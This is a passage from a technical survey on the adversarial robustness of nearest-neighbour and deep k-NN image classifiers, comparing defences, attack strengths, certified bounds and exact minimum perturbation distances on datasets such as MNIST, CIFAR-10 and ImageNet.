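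Zhang and colleagues use a *local polynomial* classifier rather than k-NN. It divides the input space into boxes, fits a polynomial to the labels in each box and predicts class 1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. When η is equally smooth in every direction, the best box width is of the order of n^(−1/(2β+d)) or r^(1/(β+1)), whichever is larger. The first term is the usual width without an attacker, and the second accounts for the attacker. In regression (predicting a number), the attacker term is only r. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, the attacker term is 0.1 for classification and 0.01 for regression.

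In k-NN, the distance to the k-th neighbour plays a similar role to the box width, so the argument suggests using a larger k when r is larger. But Zhang and colleagues don't show that k-NN can match their classifier's performance.

### The best rate and its limits

The *minimax rate* describes the smallest excess risk that any learning method can guarantee for every distribution that meets the assumptions. Here it also depends on α, which describes how rarely η is close to 1/2: the probability that η is within t of 1/2 must be at most a constant times t^α. When αβ is less than 1 and η is equally smooth in every direction, the minimax adversarial excess risk is of the order of

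n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

More training data reduces the first term but not the second, which remains even if the distribution is known exactly. When η is smoother in some features than in others, the second term depends on the least smooth feature. Extra smoothness in the other features speeds up learning but doesn't reduce the attack's effect.

Adversarial robustness can also conflict with ordinary accuracy. In an example with one feature, β = 1, α = 1/2 and r = n^(−1/2), the best possible adversarial excess risk is of order n^(−3/8), but a method that also achieves the best rate for ordinary accuracy can only reach n^(−1/3). Ignoring constants, the ratio between them is n^(1/24), which grows so slowly that it is still less than 2 for a million training points.

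None of this helps much with raw images. With β = 1, α = 1/2 and d = 784, the first term is n^(−1.5/786), which is still 0.98 for 60,000 training images. The theory also assumes that inputs fill the whole space with a density that never gets close to zero, which excludes the thin surfaces that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study.

In low dimensions, the extra smoothing appears to reduce error. Zhang and colleagues compared five methods on 569 breast cancer cases with three features, using 100 random splits into training and test data. They set up every method for a radius of 0.08 and averaged the test error over 17 radii from 0 to 0.08. The local polynomial had a mean error of 6.4%, compared with 6.8% and 7.0% for two adversarially trained neural networks, 8.9% for pruned k-NN and 9.6% for the 2018 robust 1-NN. Both nearest-neighbour methods had higher errors than the local polynomial at every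 radius, including zero. Editing the training set for the largest radius may have removed too many points for the smaller ones, so the averages could understate how well pruning works when its r matches the attack.

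## Nearest neighbours on neural-network features

Pruning and a larger k change how a classifier uses its training points, but not the distances between images. Distance between raw pixels is often a poor measure of whether two images show the same thing. Two photographs of the same dog in different poses can be farther apart than photographs of a dog and a cat against the same background, so k-NN on pixels tends to be inaccurate for images much harder to classify than handwritten digits.

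A neural network can provide better distances than raw pixels do. Its *encoder*, the part before the final decision, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Training usually moves images of the same class closer together in this feature space. A deep k-NN classifier takes its vote among the training images whose features are closest to those of the input. On MNIST with k = 75, Sitawarin and Wagner measured 98.7% accuracy with a network's features and 94.6% with raw pixels.

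The attacker still changes pixels, so ε* is still a distance in the input space. But it now depends on how the features change with the pixels, as well as on where the training points lie.

### Votes at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, compare an input with the training set at every layer of an ordinary trained network. Their design works as follows:

1. Run every training image through the network and store the output of each layer.
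2. Run the input through the network. At each layer, find the 75 training images whose stored outputs are most similar to the input's.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the label's *nonconformity*.
4. Compare the count with those of a *calibration set*, a few hundred labelled images that the network did not train on. The label's score is the share of calibration images whose true label has a count at least as high.
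5. Predict the label with the highest score. That score is the prediction's *credibility*.

A network with four layers gives 300 neighbours. Suppose 290 of them are 6s and 10 are 5s, so the label 6 has a nonconformity of 10 and the label 5 has one of 290. If 300 of 750 calibration images have a nonconformity of 10 or more, the prediction is 6 with a credibility of 0.4. The more neighbours a label has, the lower its nonconformity, so, apart from ties, the prediction is the most common label among all 300 neighbours, and calibration affects only its credibility.

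Papernot and McDaniel expected this to expose adversarial examples. A small change to the pixels has little effect on the first layer, but the effect grows through the network. The early neighbours should therefore still have the correct label, while the later ones have a different label. This mismatch should lower the credibility or even restore the right answer.

They tested the design with three existing attacks. One takes a single gradient step, one takes many small steps, and the Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the shortest ℓ2 perturbation that changes the network's label. The table lists accuracy for the network alone, then for the nearest-neighbour design.

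| Dataset | Single step | Many steps | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

All three attacks were designed to change the network's own output, not the nearest-neighbour vote. This matters most for the impressive results in the last column, which come from the Carlini–Wagner attack. That attack moves an input only just past the network's decision boundary. The vote has a different boundary, so such a short perturbation often leaves the vote unchanged, though a slightly longer one might have changed it.

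Papernot and McDaniel also tried attacking the neighbours' vote directly. The attack picks the image from another class whose first-layer output is closest to the input's, then changes the input, within an ℓ∞ limit, so that its first-layer output resembles that image's. They report that such attacks often had to change what the input showed before the prediction changed.

The attack is meant to make the input resemble a particular image, but an attacker can change the label just by getting a majority of the neighbours to come from another class. When Sitawarin and Wagner repeated the attack on MNIST with a limit of 0.2 per pixel, the design still classified 88.9% of images correctly. Their 2019 gradient attack reduced accuracy to 17.4% under the same limit.

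### One vote at a single layer

Sitawarin and Wagner simplified the design in 2019. They train a network, freeze its weights and store the training images' features from one layer. To classify an input, they find the 75 training images with the closest features in Euclidean distance and take a majority vote of their labels. The vote replaces the network's last layer, so the network doesn't have to be trained as a classifier. They also tried autoencoders, which learn to compress and reconstruct images, and networks that learn to recognise how far an image has been rotated.

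Sitawarin and Wagner claimed to surpass the best existing defences, with a mean perturbation of 3.07 on MNIST and 2.30 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The MNIST figure came from an autoencoder, which they said was 1.7 percentage points less accurate than an earlier defence. But the autoencoder's accuracy was 95.1%, which is 3.9 points lower than that defence. The 1.7-point drop matches a different encoder, which was adversarially trained and had a mean perturbation of 3.04. In the same test, k-NN on raw pixels did better than every encoder, with a mean of 3.14.

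On CIFAR-10, replacing the last layer of an adversarially trained network with a vote raised the mean from 1.24 to 2.30 and lowered accuracy by one point. With a normally trained network, the same replacement lowered the mean from 0.21 to 0.14.

The gradient attack behind these claims moved the input's features towards those of a fixed group of images from another class. The networks without a vote were tested with the Carlini–Wagner attack instead, so the rise from 1.24 to 2.30 involves a change of attack as well as a change of classifier. Sitawarin and Wagner checked some results with a much slower attack that uses only predicted labels. One encoder, adversarially trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, had looked extremely robust, but the slower attack found perturbations with a mean size of about 2.0 on 100 images. For two other encoders, the slower attack did no better than the gradient attack.

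### A database of billions of images

In *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019) assume that most adversarial images are unlike anything a camera could have recorded. Their defence finds the real photographs most similar to the input in a huge database and classifies those instead.

A network computes features and class probabilities in advance for every image in the database. Given an input, the defence finds the 50 database images whose features are closest to the input's, averages their stored probabilities, and predicts the class with the highest average. The database images need no human labels because the defence uses the network's own predictions instead.

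The best version gives more weight to neighbours that the network classifies confidently. If s₁ is the probability of a neighbour's most likely class and s₂, …, s₂₁ are those of the next 20, the neighbour's weight is

w = (s₁ − s₂)³ + … + (s₁ − s₂₁)³.

A neighbour with all its probability on one class has a weight of 20. If the probability is split evenly between two classes, the weight is 19 × 0.5³, or about 2.4, and if it is equal for all classes, the weight is zero. This weighting reduces the influence of database images that show none of these classes.

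Dubey and colleagues tested the defence on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each perturbation had an ℓ2 length equal to 6% of the image's ℓ2 length. The attacker used either the same network as the defence or a smaller one.

| Database | No attack | Attack on the same network | Attack on a smaller network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion social media images | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
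| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |

The billion images with relevant hashtags did better than 50 billion random ones. The larger database also used more heavily compressed features, so the choice of images may not explain the whole difference.

Here too, the attacks in the table targeted the network's output without accounting for the neighbour search. Dubey and colleagues then designed two attacks against their own defence. They report that it breaks when the attacker knows everything about it, but still works when the attacker knows the network and has only a much smaller database. A 2019 review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, also describes the defence as effective only against attackers with incomplete knowledge. Keeping the database secret makes short adversarial perturbations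 harder to find, but it doesn't increase ε*.

### Why the quadratic program no longer applies

In feature space, the bisectors are still flat and the cells are still polyhedra. But an attacker can't choose the features directly, only the input perturbation δ. The condition for moving closer to xⱼ than to xᵢ is linear in the features f(z + δ) but not in δ, because f is a neural network.

In a one-dimensional example, inputs are numbers between −2 and 2, and the encoder squares them. A 1-NN classifier has a training point of class A at 0 and one of class B at 2, with features 0 and 4. The label changes at 2 in feature space but at ±√2 (about ±1.41) in input space, so class B occupies two separate intervals. Linear inequalities can only describe a convex region, so no single quadratic program covers both intervals.

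Solving the program in feature space wouldn't help much either. It would give the smallest change to the features, which may not correspond to the smallest change to the pixels. There may also be no image with the resulting features.

An encoder made of ReLU units is linear within each region of input space where no unit switches on or off, so a quadratic program would still work within each region. But a large network has far too many regions to search.

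### How the gradient attack passes through the encoder

The gradient attack from 2020 only requires knowing how the features respond to small changes in the pixels. It compares the features of the perturbed input with those of the guide samples and calculates the same hinge loss as before. *Backpropagation*, which is used to train neural networks, then converts the gradient of the loss with respect to the features into a gradient with respect to the pixels.

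For one guide sample g, the gradient of the squared feature distance is

2Jᵀ(f(z + δ) − f(g)),

where J is the *Jacobian*, a matrix that records how much each feature changes in response to each pixel. The attack then changes the pixels by one step and repeats the calculation.

The encoder can leave a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow. In the squaring example, J is 2x at an input x, so the gradient of the squared distance to class B is 4x(x² − 4). This is zero at x = 0, even though the label changes 1.41 away. The random noise and extra starting points in the 2020 attack help it escape such points.

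Sitawarin and Wagner adapted the attack to each design with few changes. For the design that takes votes at every layer, they summed the losses from all layers, with a separate distance threshold for each layer, but took the guide samples from the first layer alone. The single-layer design uses only one such loss. The design of Dubey and colleagues averages each layer's features over the image and then projects them onto fewer dimensions, and the gradient passes through both steps.

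### What the stronger attack found on MNIST

Sitawarin and Wagner attacked the first 100 test images that each model classified correctly. They tested each design with a normally trained encoder and with an adversarially trained one.

| Classifier | Normal encoder: accuracy | Normal encoder: mean ℓ2 length | Adversarially trained encoder: accuracy | Adversarially trained encoder: mean ℓ2 length |
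|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own output | 98.8% | 1.397 | 96.5% | 2.826 |
| Votes at every layer | 98.8% | 1.754 | 97.7% | 2.463 |
| Vote at a single layer | 99.1% | 1.518 | 98.7% | 2.299 |
| Database design | 98.4% | 1.261 | 96.8% | 2.398 |
| k-NN on raw pixels, k = 5 | 96.7% | 2.187 | – | – |

With a normal encoder, voting at every layer increased the mean by 26% compared with the network's own output, and voting at a single layer increased it by 9%. The database design reduced it by 10%. All three did worse than k-NN on raw pixels, although they were more accurate.

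With an adversarially trained encoder, every nearest-neighbour vote was more accurate than the network alone but had a mean perturbation 13% to 19% smaller. The single-layer design gained 2.2 percentage points of accuracy, and its mean perturbation was 19% smaller.

The encoder mattered far more than the vote. Replacing a normal encoder with an adversarially trained one raised the mean by 40% for votes at every layer, 51% for a single layer and 90% for the database design. This test favoured adversarial training, which prepared the network for ℓ2 perturbations, the kind the attack searched for.

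The smaller differences between classifiers are less reliable. Each mean comes from 100 images, and Sitawarin and Wagner give no error margins. They also used the Carlini–Wagner attack on the networks without a vote, so a difference of 9% could come from the different attacks. All the figures are upper bounds. The designs also used different numbers of neighbours (75 per layer, 5 for the single layer and 50 for the database design).

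The test is least informative about the defence of Dubey and colleagues. Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt it for MNIST, with 64 features, equal weights for all neighbours and the training set as its database. They didn't test it on ImageNet, and their attacker had the whole database, which the defence relies on keeping secret. They accept that their results don't show that the original defence would fail.

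### Can credibility expose an attack?

Papernot and McDaniel's design can also refuse to classify inputs with low credibility, which may block some adversarial examples. Sitawarin and Wagner tested this in 2019 with a credibility threshold of 0.1. It reduced accuracy on ordinary MNIST images from 98.8% to 91.2%, because the design rejected some images it would have classified correctly. Although the attack was not designed to raise credibility, 28% of the successful adversarial examples still passed the threshold when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2, and 43% passed at a limit of 0.3.

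Li and colleagues report that their imitation attack produced examples with a mean credibility of 0.461 and a mean length of 3.005, against 0.104 and 3.476 for the ℓ∞ version of the 2019 gradient attack. This comparison somewhat exaggerates their attack's advantage, because the ℓ2 version of the gradient attack reached a credibility of 0.376 with a mean length of 3.375.

For the stronger attack, Sitawarin and Wagner made credibility part of the goal by saving a perturbation only if enough neighbours belonged to the new class, instead of saving the shortest one that changed the label.

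| Requirement | Credibility | Mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Change the label | very low | 1.754 |
| About 98% of neighbours agree | at least 0.275 | 3.392 |
| All neighbours agree | 1 | 4.032 |

Requiring near-complete agreement almost doubled the mean length of the perturbations. The changes were clearly visible and contained parts of the new digit, so it is debatable whether these images are still adversarial examples. Sitawarin and Wagner conclude that credibility may be a good filter for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, but add that a better attack could prove them wrong.

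The filter would also reject many ordinary images. Credibility is an input's rank against the calibration images, so a threshold of 0.275 can reject up to about 27% of ordinary inputs. In the 2019 test, about 55% of ordinary images had a credibility between 0.9 and 1. This suggests that a rule requiring complete agreement would reject almost half of them, since a single neighbour with a different label would lower the credibility from 1 to about 0.45. If the threshold were low enough to be usable, an attacker would need smaller perturbations than those in the table.

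### How much the encoder stretches distances

A simple bound connects robustness in feature space with robustness in the input space. Suppose the encoder stretches distances by at most a factor L, so that for any two inputs u and v,

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L‖u − v‖.

Let ε*_F be the length of the shortest change to the input's features that changes the vote. A perturbation δ of the pixels moves the features by at most L‖δ‖. To change the label, it has to move them by at least ε*_F, so

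ε* ≥ ε*_F / L.

If ε*_F is 2 and L is 1, no perturbation of the pixels shorter than 2 can change the label. If L is 100, the bound guarantees this only for perturbations shorter than 0.02. The same argument works for any number of neighbours and any way of breaking ties.

In the squaring example, L is 4 because the encoder stretches distances most near the ends of the range. An input at 0.5 has a feature of 0.25, which is 1.75 from the boundary at 2. The bound on ε* is therefore 1.75/4, or about 0.44, while the true value is √2 − 0.5, or about 0.91. The bound is loose because it applies the largest stretching factor to the whole path to the boundary.

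Any certificate for k-NN also works for deep k-NN if we compute it on the features and divide the certified radius by L, the Lipschitz constant of the feature network. Sitawarin and Wagner did this in 2019 with the half-gap certificate, for 1-NN and L = 1. The single-bisector certificate would be at least as strong.

An encoder with L = 1 can't increase the distance between two images, and it usually reduces it. Sitawarin and Wagner's mean certificate fell from 0.957 on raw pixels to 0.858 after the first layer of such an encoder, 0.430 after the third and 0.391 at its narrowest layer. Accuracy rose only from 96.8% to 97.5%. Features that preserve distances perfectly would avoid this loss, but k-NN would be no more accurate on them than on pixels.

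### What the vote can and cannot repair

A vote can keep a margin only if the encoder preserves it. If a small change to a 4 gives it exactly the same features as a stored 9, every classifier that uses only the features must give both images the same label, whatever k is and however it counts the votes. This may be one reason why voting at every layer did best with a normal encoder, since the change has had less chance to grow by the first layer.

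Robustness depends on how far the encoder stretches an adversarial change compared with the gaps between classes, so L alone is not enough to judge an encoder. For example, multiplying every feature by 100 also multiplies L by 100, but ε*_F grows by the same factor, so every vote and the bound on ε* stay the same.

Sitawarin and Wagner measured stretching as the largest factor by which each encoder magnifies a tiny change to a given image. They averaged this factor over 1,000 test images, so the result is at most L. The table compares this average with the mean perturbation their 2019 attack needed with k = 75.

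| Encoder | Mean stretching | Mean ℓ2 length |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained autoencoder | 0.29 | 3.020 |
| None (raw pixels) | 1 | 3.139 |
| Autoencoder | 1.47 | 3.072 |
| Adversarially trained classifier | 1.76 | 3.038 |
| Variational autoencoder | 2.12 | 2.086 |
| Normally trained classifier | 26.24 | 2.105 |
| Classifier trained to cluster each class | 37.83 | 1.713 |

The encoders that stretch tiny changes least are generally the most robust, but the correlation is not strong. The normally trained classifier stretches them 12 times as much as the variational autoencoder (which learns with random noise in its features), yet the two have almost the same mean perturbation, probably because the classifier also moves the classes farther apart.

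The encoder trained to cluster each class had the highest accuracy, 99.4%, but the shortest mean perturbation, so clustering alone does not ensure robustness. Normal training lowered the estimated intrinsic dimension of the data from 12.9 to 8.5, which should favour robustness according to Amsaleg and colleagues, but the mean perturbation was still a third shorter than with raw pixels.

### Distance-based heads on recent networks

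A network's *head* is the final step, which turns features into a label. Most networks use a linear head, which multiplies the features by a list of weights for each class and picks the class with the highest total. Wang (2026) argues in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* that linear heads contribute to networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples, and that changing only the head can reduce it substantially.

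The alternative to a linear head is a distance-based head, which has one central point, or centroid, per class and picks the class whose centroid is closest to the features. This makes it a 1-NN classifier with one prototype per class. Wang trained a CIFAR-10 network with each kind of head, without adversarial training. Under a gradient attack with a very small ℓ∞ limit, the linear version's accuracy collapsed, while the distance-based version's accuracy stayed high.

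The rule itself can't be the reason. For features f and a centroid cᵢ,

−‖f − cᵢ‖² = 2cᵢ · f − ‖cᵢ‖² − ‖f‖².

The last term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class is predicted. The other terms form a linear head with weights 2cᵢ and constant −‖cᵢ‖² for each class. On the same encoder, this head gives every input the same label as the distance-based head, so ε* is identical too.

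Any real difference must therefore come from what the networks learn, including the centroid positions and the encoder. Part of the measured difference could also come from the attack, because a gradient attack uses the gradients of the scores, and two heads that always predict the same label can still produce different scores.

Wang's theoretical argument compares how much each kind of score changes, relative to its size, when the features move. In high dimensions, the features are almost perpendicular to the weights of most classes. On an ImageNet network, the mean angle was 90.0° for wrong classes and 66.8° for the right one. The scores for wrong classes are therefore close to zero, so even a small change is large relative to the score. But if the winning score is 10, another score can double from 0.01 to 0.02 without affecting the label. Wang acknowledges that the analysis covers individual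 scores and does not establish how they affect the overall prediction.

### A hybrid head and its tests

Replacing the head on large networks gave mixed results. On one CIFAR-100 network (100 classes), a simple distance-based head improved accuracy under attack by 4.6%, but Wang reports this gain for only one gradient attack. On the leading adversarially trained ImageNet network, the distance-based head lowered accuracy under attack from 58.3% to 55.1%.

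Wang therefore proposes a hybrid. During training, it keeps a running average of each class's features as one set of centroids. For each batch of inputs, it calculates a second set from the labels that the linear head predicts. A learned linear function combines the two sets, and each input gets the label of the closest combined centroid. An input's label can thus depend on the other inputs in its batch, so its ε* isn't well defined unless the rest of the batch is fixed.

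Wang added this head to networks that were already adversarially trained and then fine-tuned them on adversarial examples.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Networks | Gain in accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 4 | 1.6 to 5.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 3 | 0.4 to 1.8 points |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 4 | 1.5 to 2.7 points |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy without an attack fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points.

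Wang adapted the attacks to the hybrid head. Ordinary gradient attacks work poorly on it because the batch centroids shift abruptly when the linear head changes a label. Wang therefore attacked two substitutes, the linear head and a version of the hybrid that replaces hard labels with probabilities, and tested the resulting images on the real classifier. Another attack used random search instead of gradients. The reported accuracy is the lowest that any of these attacks produced.

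This is a much stricter test than the first evaluations of the 2018 and 2019 designs, but it still has gaps. An image that fools a substitute may not fool the real classifier, even when a nearby image would. To save computing time, Wang used 40 attack steps instead of the usual 100 and left out an attack that searches for minimum-norm perturbations. The CIFAR tests used 2,500 images, a quarter of the test set, so the smallest gain on CIFAR-100 is about ten images.

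The fine-tuning makes the cause of the gains harder to identify, because the original networks received no extra training. One comparison, on the leading ImageNet network, partly addresses this. The hybrid reached 60.6% accuracy under attack, but only 55.3% when Wang replaced its distances with a linear score. This supports using distances within this design. However, the linear version was also 4.9 points less accurate on unperturbed images, so it may have trained badly.

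In *Robust Nearest Neighbour Retrieval Using Targeted Manifold Manipulation*, Ghosh, Harikumar and Rana (2025) fine-tune a network for each query so that adding a small patch moves the query, and training images like it, into an extra class. Their certificate assumes that the patched query's score for that class is at least γ above every other score, and that no score changes by more than L times the length of a perturbation. The patched query then stays in the extra class under any perturbation shorter than γ/(2L). Their experiments measure how well the method retrieves images from noisy queries, which is a weaker test than an attack.

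## What exact answers teach about testing other classifiers

For most classifiers, nobody can compute ε* in a reasonable time, so researchers run attacks and report the lengths of the adversarial perturbations they find. For 1-NN and a few other simple classifiers, we can compare those lengths with the true minimum and measure how far off the attacks are.

### How far attacks overshoot

An attack's *overshoot ratio* is the mean length of its perturbations divided by the mean ε* on the same inputs. A ratio of 1 means that the attack is optimal. The exact 1-NN distances, which come from quadratic programs, give these ratios:

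| Attack on 1-NN | Images | Overshoot ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed substitute | MNIST | 1.08 |
| 2020 gradient attack | MNIST 3s and 5s | 1.11 |
| Straight towards a nearby image | MNIST | 1.24 |
| 2019 gradient attack | MNIST 3s and 5s | 1.39 |
| Towards the average image of another class | MNIST | 3.06 |
| Towards the average image of another class | Fashion-MNIST | 3.70 |

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of test on a neural network. They used a network small enough for exact answers, with three layers of 24 ReLU units, which still labelled 97% of MNIST images correctly.

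Their exact method relies on Reluplex, a program that, given a network, an image and a distance, either returns an adversarial example within that distance or proves that there is none. The researchers first ran the Carlini–Wagner attack to get an upper limit on the minimum distance. They then used Reluplex in a binary search until the upper and lower limits were within 0.001 of each other. With ten images and nine wrong labels for each, they had 90 cases per network and norm.

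| Training | Norm | Cases solved | Attack, mean length | True minimum, mean length | Overshoot ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | ℓ∞ | 38 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 1.11 |
| Adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 1.09 |
| Normal | ℓ1 | 6 | 1.94 | 1.731 | 1.12 |
| Adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 1.01 |

The ℓ1 cases were harder because Reluplex handles ReLU units but doesn't directly support absolute values. The researchers wrote |x| as ReLU(2x) − x, which adds a ReLU unit for each of the 784 pixels.

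These ratios mostly describe the easier cases. For the normally trained network under ℓ∞, the attack's mean perturbation length was 0.042 on the 38 solved cases and 0.063 on all 90. Reluplex ran out of time on the rest, which tended to lie farther from the boundary, so the attack's error on them is unknown.

Errors on individual images can also be much larger than the averages. Carlini and colleagues report that in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's result, because the attack had settled in a local minimum. The attack found the true minimum when they started it with a small step in that direction, but random steps did not help much. So getting the same length from repeated gradient attacks with random starting points is weak evidence that the length is optimal.

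If the attack did badly on an image for one target label, it often did badly for others too. For example, for the digit 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum distances were 21% to 47% shorter than those the attack found.

The exact distances also show that adversarial training made this small network more robust on average. On the 35 ℓ∞ cases that Reluplex solved for both versions, training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can overturn that result for those cases. In 7 of the 35, however, the minimum distance became shorter, by 12.8% on average.

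The attack alone would have given a factor of 4.3. It overestimated both means, but by similar ratios, so the errors nearly cancelled. A comparison between two classifiers can therefore be accurate even when the attack overestimates both distances, provided it does so by similar ratios.

### The same attack on a different classifier

We can't count on that. Yang and colleagues computed exact ℓ∞ distances for both 1-NN and single decision trees on their nine datasets, and ran the same black-box attack on both. Their figures show how the overshoot ratio changes with the classifier:

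| Dataset | 1-NN, exact | 1-NN, attack | Ratio | Tree, exact | Tree, attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 0.151 | 0.336 | 2.2 | 0.070 | 0.139 | 2.0 |
| Cancer | 0.137 | 0.364 | 2.7 | 0.255 | 0.334 | 1.3 |
| Covtype | 0.066 | 0.199 | 3.0 | 0.051 | 0.083 | 1.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.035 | 0.112 | 3.2 | 0.085 | 0.133 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0 and 6 | 0.029 | 0.140 | 4.8 | 0.079 | 0.134 | 1.7 |
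| Fashion-MNIST, 3 and 5 | 0.075 | 0.244 | 3.3 | 0.115 | 0.185 | 1.6 |
| Fourclass | 0.090 | 0.124 | 1.4 | 0.137 | 0.197 | 1.4 |
| Halfmoon | 0.058 | 0.129 | 2.2 | 0.085 | 0.148 | 1.7 |
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 0.070 | 0.251 | 3.6 | 0.123 | 0.171 | 1.4 |

The attack overshoots the true minimum by a factor of 1.3 to 2.0 on trees and 1.4 to 4.8 on 1-NN. A tester therefore can't measure an attack's error on an easy classifier and use it to correct results on a harder one. On Fashion-MNIST classes 0 and 6, dividing the 1-NN result by the tree's overshoot factor gives 0.083, almost three times the true value.

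The attack also ranks the two classifiers incorrectly on four of the nine datasets (Cancer, both Fashion-MNIST pairs and MNIST). The tree is more robust by exact distance on all four, but the attack makes 1-NN look more robust. Each mean covers 100 inputs that the given classifier labels correctly, so the two classifiers may not have been tested on the same inputs. This affects how well the exact distances can be compared between classifiers, but it doesn't explain why the attack and the exact method disagree.

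An attack reverses the robustness ranking of two classifiers when its overshoot differs between them by a larger factor than their robustness does. On Cancer, the tree's mean ε* is 1.86 times that of 1-NN, but the attack overshoots 2.03 times as much on 1-NN as on the tree.

### How a stronger attack reordered the deep k-NN designs

For deep k-NN there are no exact distances, but a stronger attack can still expose a wrong ranking. Sitawarin and Wagner ran both their 2019 and 2020 attacks on each design on MNIST, with these mean ℓ2 lengths:

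| Classifier | 2019 attack | 2020 attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN on raw pixels, k = 5 | 3.319 | 2.187 |
| Single layer, adversarially trained encoder | 2.935 | 2.299 |
| Database design, adversarially trained encoder | 2.699 | 2.398 |
| Every layer, adversarially trained encoder | 2.679 | 2.463 |
| Single layer, normal encoder | 2.096 | 1.518 |
| Database design, normal encoder | 2.006 | 1.261 |
| Every layer, normal encoder | 1.993 | 1.754 |

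The adversarially trained network without a vote had a mean of 2.826. Under the 2019 attack, k-NN on raw pixels and the single-layer design with an adversarially trained encoder appear to beat it. Under the 2020 attack, their means are 23% and 19% lower than the network's. The 2020 attack also reverses the order of the three designs with adversarially trained encoders. The database design with a normal encoder goes from 44% above the ordinary network's mean of 1.397 to 10% below it.

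The 2019 attack's perturbations were between 1.09 and 1.59 times as long as those of the 2020 attack, depending on the classifier. The 2019 attack overshot the smallest adversarial perturbation by at least these factors, since the 2020 attack can overshoot too. The 2019 attack also failed completely on 3% to 6% of the images for three of the classifiers.

The new order isn't certain either, because the networks without a vote were tested with a different attack. If that attack overshot by 15% on the adversarially trained network, that network's true mean would be about 2.46, the same as the length found for votes at every layer. To prove that one classifier has a larger mean ε* than another, we need a certified lower bound for the first that exceeds an attack's upper bound for the second.

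Sitawarin and Wagner connect the failures of weak attacks on deep k-NN with *gradient obfuscation*, also called gradient masking. A defence masks gradients if it makes them useless to an attacker without moving adversarial examples farther from the original inputs. They regard the local minima where these attacks get stuck as a mild instance. The plain k-NN vote is an extreme instance because its gradient is zero, although nobody designed it as a defence.

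The problem was widespread in early work on neural networks. Carlini and colleagues recount that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found vulnerabilities in seven defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were more than half of the defences accepted there.

The usual remedy is an attack adapted to the defence, like the 2020 attack on k-NN. An attack can work well on ordinary networks without those adaptations.

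### Was 1-NN really more robust than a neural network?

Wang, Liu and colleagues found that 1-NN had a far lower robust error than a convolutional network on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. They don't describe how the network was trained, which matters a great deal to this comparison.

The answer is almost certainly in Wong and Kolter (2017), *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*. Their results include a normally trained network with the same types of layers and identical error rates, to the last digit, on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They also trained the same architecture with a method designed to make it robust.

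| Dataset | Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error, lower bound | Robust error, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network, normal training | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | Network, robust training | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.41% | 27.06% | 27.06% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network, normal training | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network, robust training | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
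| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.47% | 78.25% | 78.25% |

The robustly trained network beats 1-NN in every column on both datasets. On MNIST, the proven upper bound on its robust error is less than a quarter of 1-NN's robust error. So Wang, Liu and colleagues showed only that 1-NN is more robust than a network not trained for robustness, and their result is much weaker than it first appears.

The comparison with the robust network isn't entirely fair to 1-NN, which used its training set unedited. Adversarial pruning would be the natural counterpart to robust training, but Yang and colleagues tested it only on pairs of classes, after reducing the images to 25 dimensions. Robustly training Wong and Kolter's MNIST network also took between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as normal training, about five hours on one graphics processor.

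Even against the normally trained network, the advantage of 1-NN almost disappears on Fashion-MNIST. Its robust error is at least 54.6 percentage points lower than the network's on MNIST, but the guaranteed difference on Fashion-MNIST is only 3.6 points, partly because 1-NN mislabels nearly a quarter of the unperturbed clothing images. Among correctly labelled images, an attacker can change 72% of the labels for 1-NN and at least 80% for the network.

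Wang, Liu and colleagues suggest only that nearest neighbours could be more robust for some simple data, and they say they don't claim 1-NN is the better model.

### Real vulnerability and loose verification

For the normally trained MNIST network, the attack produced misclassified images for 81.68% of the test set, so this lower bound reflects real vulnerability. For the other 18.32%, the attack found no misclassified image, but the certificate could not rule one out. Some of these test images may be robust at this radius, so the 100% upper bound may overstate the network's weakness.

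Wong and Kolter's certificate is loose because it replaces each ReLU unit with a simpler set of possible outputs. Suppose a unit's input can lie between −1 and 1. For an input of 0, the true output is 0, but the certificate allows anything up to 0.5. In general, if the input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the allowed output can exceed the true output by up to −lu/(u − l). These errors build up from layer to layer.

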